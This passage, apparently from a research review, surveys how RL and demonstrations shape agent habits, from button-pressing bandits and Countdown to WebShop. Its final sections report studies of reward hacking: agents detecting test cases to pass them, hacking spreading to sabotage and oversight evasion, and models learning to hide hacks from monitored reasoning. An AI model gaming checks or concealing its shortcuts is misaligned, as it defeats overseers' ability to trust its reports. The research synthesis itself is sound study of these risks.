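*CodeMidas* (2026) found that during RL, a coding agent came to read and search more before its first edit and to run a wider variety of checks after its last one. Attempts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than attempts without them (95 percent confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). The comparison used the same tasks and the same version of the agent, so easier tasks can't explain the difference, but the agent may have been more likely to write checks when its work was going well. If the checks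 caused the whole difference and took two extra steps, they would increase the agent's average reward as long as the penalty for each step was below 0.021 of the reward for passing.

Another approach is to reward search agents for answers that agree with their sources, as *SOAR* (2026) does. *SOAR* checks for agreement with a simple text match. Using Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge instead raised the agent's average score only from 0.416 to 0.419. But a wrong answer can pass either check. In the Stellenbrook test, an answer based on the bulletin that named the wrong director could have satisfied this part of the reward.

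### Ten buttons and fifty presses

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) studied early commitment in a much simpler setting. A model faces ten buttons with different average rewards and gets 50 presses in total. The researchers ran 64 such games with each of three Gemma 2 models. The smallest, with 2 billion parameters, tried 40 percent of the buttons on average, and the two larger ones tried 65 percent. After about ten presses, the models rarely tried a new button and mostly kept pressing the best one they had found.

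Committing early to one button resembles satisficing, but it can be sensible in a short game, because each press spent on a new button is one not spent on a good one. With 20 buttons, the larger models lost less reward over 50 presses than UCB, a standard algorithm that favors options it has rarely tried. Schmied and colleagues attribute this to the small number of presses.

The main problem was that the largest model often didn't act on its own correct calculations. When asked to carry out UCB, it identified the right button 87 percent of the time. But even when its calculation was correct, it chose the best button it had already tried 58 percent of the time and the one UCB recommended only 21 percent of the time.

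Schmied and colleagues then trained the smaller models with RL, using a pool of 512 games. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model's coverage of the buttons had risen by 12 percentage points. Coverage had fallen after the first 10,000 updates, so stopping there would have made it look as if RL worsened the habit. Adding a bonus of 1 for trying each untried button during training raised coverage from 50 to 70 percent. The bonus rewarded exploration immediately, whereas the ordinary reward did so only if a new button turned out to be better.

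RL also weakened a habit that resembles imitation. The smallest model tended to repeat the most common action in its history even when it led to low rewards. In histories that ended with no more than ten repetitions, RL cut these choices from 70 to 35 percent, but the habit remained strong after many repetitions. Schmied and colleagues suspect that it comes from supervised pretraining and compare it to the way cloned agents copy their own previous actions.

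Good demonstrations worked better than RL here. After training on 32,000 games played by UCB, the small model performed about as well as UCB. Imitation was well suited to this case because UCB played an excellent strategy and based its choices only on what the model could see. People browsing the web rarely meet either condition.

### RL strengthens what is already there

RL can have very different effects on models with different starting habits. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, the same RL training on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models began with similarly low scores, but after 250 training steps Qwen solved about 60 percent of the puzzles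 and Llama about 30 percent.

Before RL, Qwen was already more likely to check its work and abandon a failing approach. To find out whether these habits mattered, Gandhi and colleagues trained Llama on examples of them, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the RL. Llama did as well as Qwen or better. Examples that contained the same behavior but ended in wrong answers worked just as well. Training on empty reasoning or meaningless text of the same length left Llama at about 30 to 35 percent, so extra length alone couldn't explain the improvement.

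When the examples showed four habits, RL made checking and backtracking more frequent, but made setting subgoals and working backward from the target rarer. The two that became rarer persisted when the examples paired either of them only with backtracking. Whether an inherited habit survives RL can therefore depend on what other methods the agent has learned.

Training on examples with empty reasoning also made Qwen stop exploring the useful behaviors. Human recordings that show no checks might similarly harm a search agent by making its existing checks too rare for RL to reinforce. But this experiment used written arithmetic, where it is easy to tell whether an answer reaches the target. Checking a claim on the web takes extra searches and may not show whether the claim is true.

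Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained their own models, which gave them unusually good control over what the models had learned before RL. They mixed general mathematical text with sets of worked problems in recognizable formats. Some solutions were short programs in one of two styles, and others were in ordinary language. RL then rewarded only correct answers to school mathematics problems. The models quickly settled on one format and mostly stopped using the others.

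RL didn't always settle on the format the model used most at the start. A 150-million-parameter model initially wrote 62 percent of its solutions in one programming style and 28 percent in a second, more accurate style. RL made it use the second style almost exclusively. In another experiment, the researchers doubled the amount of training data in the first style. The model started with similar proportions and the second style was still more accurate, but RL settled on the first. The model ended up less accurate than in the first experiment.

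So neither initial frequency nor initial success fully predicts which habit RL will amplify. The extra practice may have made the first style easier to improve, but the experiment doesn't show this. A larger model trained on one of the same mixtures settled on ordinary language, even though this was initially its rarest format, and was more accurate than the small model.

Even when the narrowing raised the accuracy of single answers, it made the model slightly less likely to find the right answer at least once in 64 attempts. A stronger penalty for departing from the starting model preserved some of the variety and kept final accuracy about the same. A penalty like WebGPT's might likewise preserve a useful but uncommon habit, such as reading past the top result.

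These experiments tracked formats and arithmetic rather than clicks or searches, but they show that an RL-trained agent's dominant habit can come from a minority of its earlier training data, and that RL can converge on a worse method when a better one is available.

*Select and Improve* (2026) gives a more favorable account of amplification, in which models learn through RL which strategy suits which problem. Its models could reason in two ways and were trained on two kinds of problem, mixed 50–50, 75–25 or 90–10. In each case, the share of forward reasoning after RL closely matched the share of problems that suited it, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The 90–10 case alone might look as if RL had blindly amplified one habit.

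A search agent could similarly learn to stop after one page on easy questions and read several on hard ones, but it would need to tell them apart before it stopped. A planted error or an outdated claim may give the agent no sign that it needs a second source, in which case it would treat a hard question as an easy one.

### Trying the links the expert didn't click

An agent can also learn from its own actions without a reward. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) start from expert demonstrations. At each recorded step, the agent proposes several other actions, tries them and records what happens. In WebShop, it might open a different product and see that its price is over the limit.

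The researchers use these results in two ways. In the first, the model learns to predict the page that follows each action, then trains on the expert demonstrations as usual. In the second, the model compares the results, explains in writing why the expert's action was better, and then learns to produce that explanation together with the action. The table shows the resulting agents' success rates in WebShop.

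| Model | Imitation only | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 60.2% | 52.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.6% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |

Early experience beat imitation in all six comparisons, with the same number of training steps. With the largest of the three models, early experience using an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation using all of them. A smaller set of demonstrations could be easier to clean, but each demonstrator's habits would also have more influence.

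In a control experiment, the same model wrote reasons for the expert's actions without seeing what other actions would have done, and success fell from 47.3 to 25.0 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to explanations that weren't based on anything the model had observed. This suggests that adding invented reasons to human recordings may hurt performance, though AgentNet's reasons came from a stronger model that could see the screen.

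Early experience doesn't by itself correct the expert's shortcuts. Both methods still train the agent to choose the expert's action, and the second also trains it to explain why that action was better than the alternatives. If the expert bought the first acceptable product, the agent might have to explain why opening a better one was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives sometimes also lead to success. The WebShop results measure success, not how many products the agents compared.

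Adding rewards afterward could address this. Zhang and colleagues applied the same RL to agents with and without early experience, in WebShop and two other settings. Agents that had learned from their own alternative actions consistently outperformed those that had only imitated experts. Agents that started RL straight from the general-purpose model did worst. Knowing what other actions lead to may give RL more good attempts to learn from, but the researchers didn't test whether this explains the results.

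*ECHO* (2026) combines the two stages for agents that use a command line. During RL, the agent also learns to predict the computer's response to each command. This roughly doubled success on TerminalBench-2.0, a set of difficult tasks, and provided much of the benefit of expert demonstrations. Agents trained this way may need fewer recordings of people, which would give them fewer chances to pick up human habits.

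### Shortcuts that no demonstrator took

RL can also reward an agent for satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A coding agent might write code that detects the test cases and returns the expected outputs. A person recording a demonstration has little reason to do this.

The agent still has to try the hack before RL can reinforce it. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which researchers sometimes made this more likely by mentioning hacks in the prompt or in earlier training documents. The models then hacked consistently across a range of settings. In these cases, RL reinforced hacks that the researchers' text had suggested.

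*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL Only* reports a 2026 attempt to reproduce a 2025 Anthropic study, in which a model that learned to hack coding tasks also became more willing to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. The reproduction used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to hack, but the wider misbehavior appeared in only some tests and runs, so it is uncertain how readily one learned shortcut leads to others.

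Training on examples of hacking can spread it more directly. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models including GPT-4.1 to imitate hacks that caused only minor harm. Successful hacking on tasks where it caused serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. After training on tasks without any oversight, hacking that required the model to evade oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, so the habit didn't have to generalize far.

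This result came from imitation, not RL. It suggests that if workers did game their instructions while recording demonstrations, an agent could learn to do the same in more serious cases. But in the same study, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro already hacked more than half of the tasks that required both serious harm and evading oversight, without this extra training. An agent's hacking is therefore weak evidence that it learned to hack from its demonstrators.

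Agents can also game search rewards. *What Broke & Why* describes developing a search agent with 4 billion parameters as a long fight to design a reward that it couldn't cheat. An agent rewarded for citing several pages, for example, might cite pages that copy one another.

### Hiding the shortcut

A penalty for describing a shortcut can teach an agent to stop mentioning it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives an example from a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26 percent more frequent in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

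If the number of hacks also rose by 26 percent, silent hacks became about four times as common, while openly discussed ones fell by only a tenth. This estimate is rough because features associated with hacking don't directly count hacks. Google also examined a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

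Policy-gradient updates can train a model to hide its hacks because they give more weight to outputs that earn more reward. If a hack earns full reward when the model doesn't mention it and less when it does, the update favors undisclosed hacks over disclosed ones. It favors an honest solution over an undisclosed hack only if the honest solution earns more.

Reasoning may become misleading even without a penalty aimed at it. In the 2026 reproduction of Anthropic's study, models in the runs that included the usual penalty for departing from the starting model learned to hack while their reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. A likely cause is that the reasoning is much longer than the hack, so keeping the reasoning normal avoids most of the penalty, while a small change to the code earns the reward.

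A model can also be more careful than its written reasoning shows. Late in its Countdown training, Qwen stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one combination after another until it found the answer. Counting verification phrases would have made it look as if Qwen had stopped checking. For a search agent, an ordered record of the pages it opened is better evidence of a shortcut than its own account of the search.
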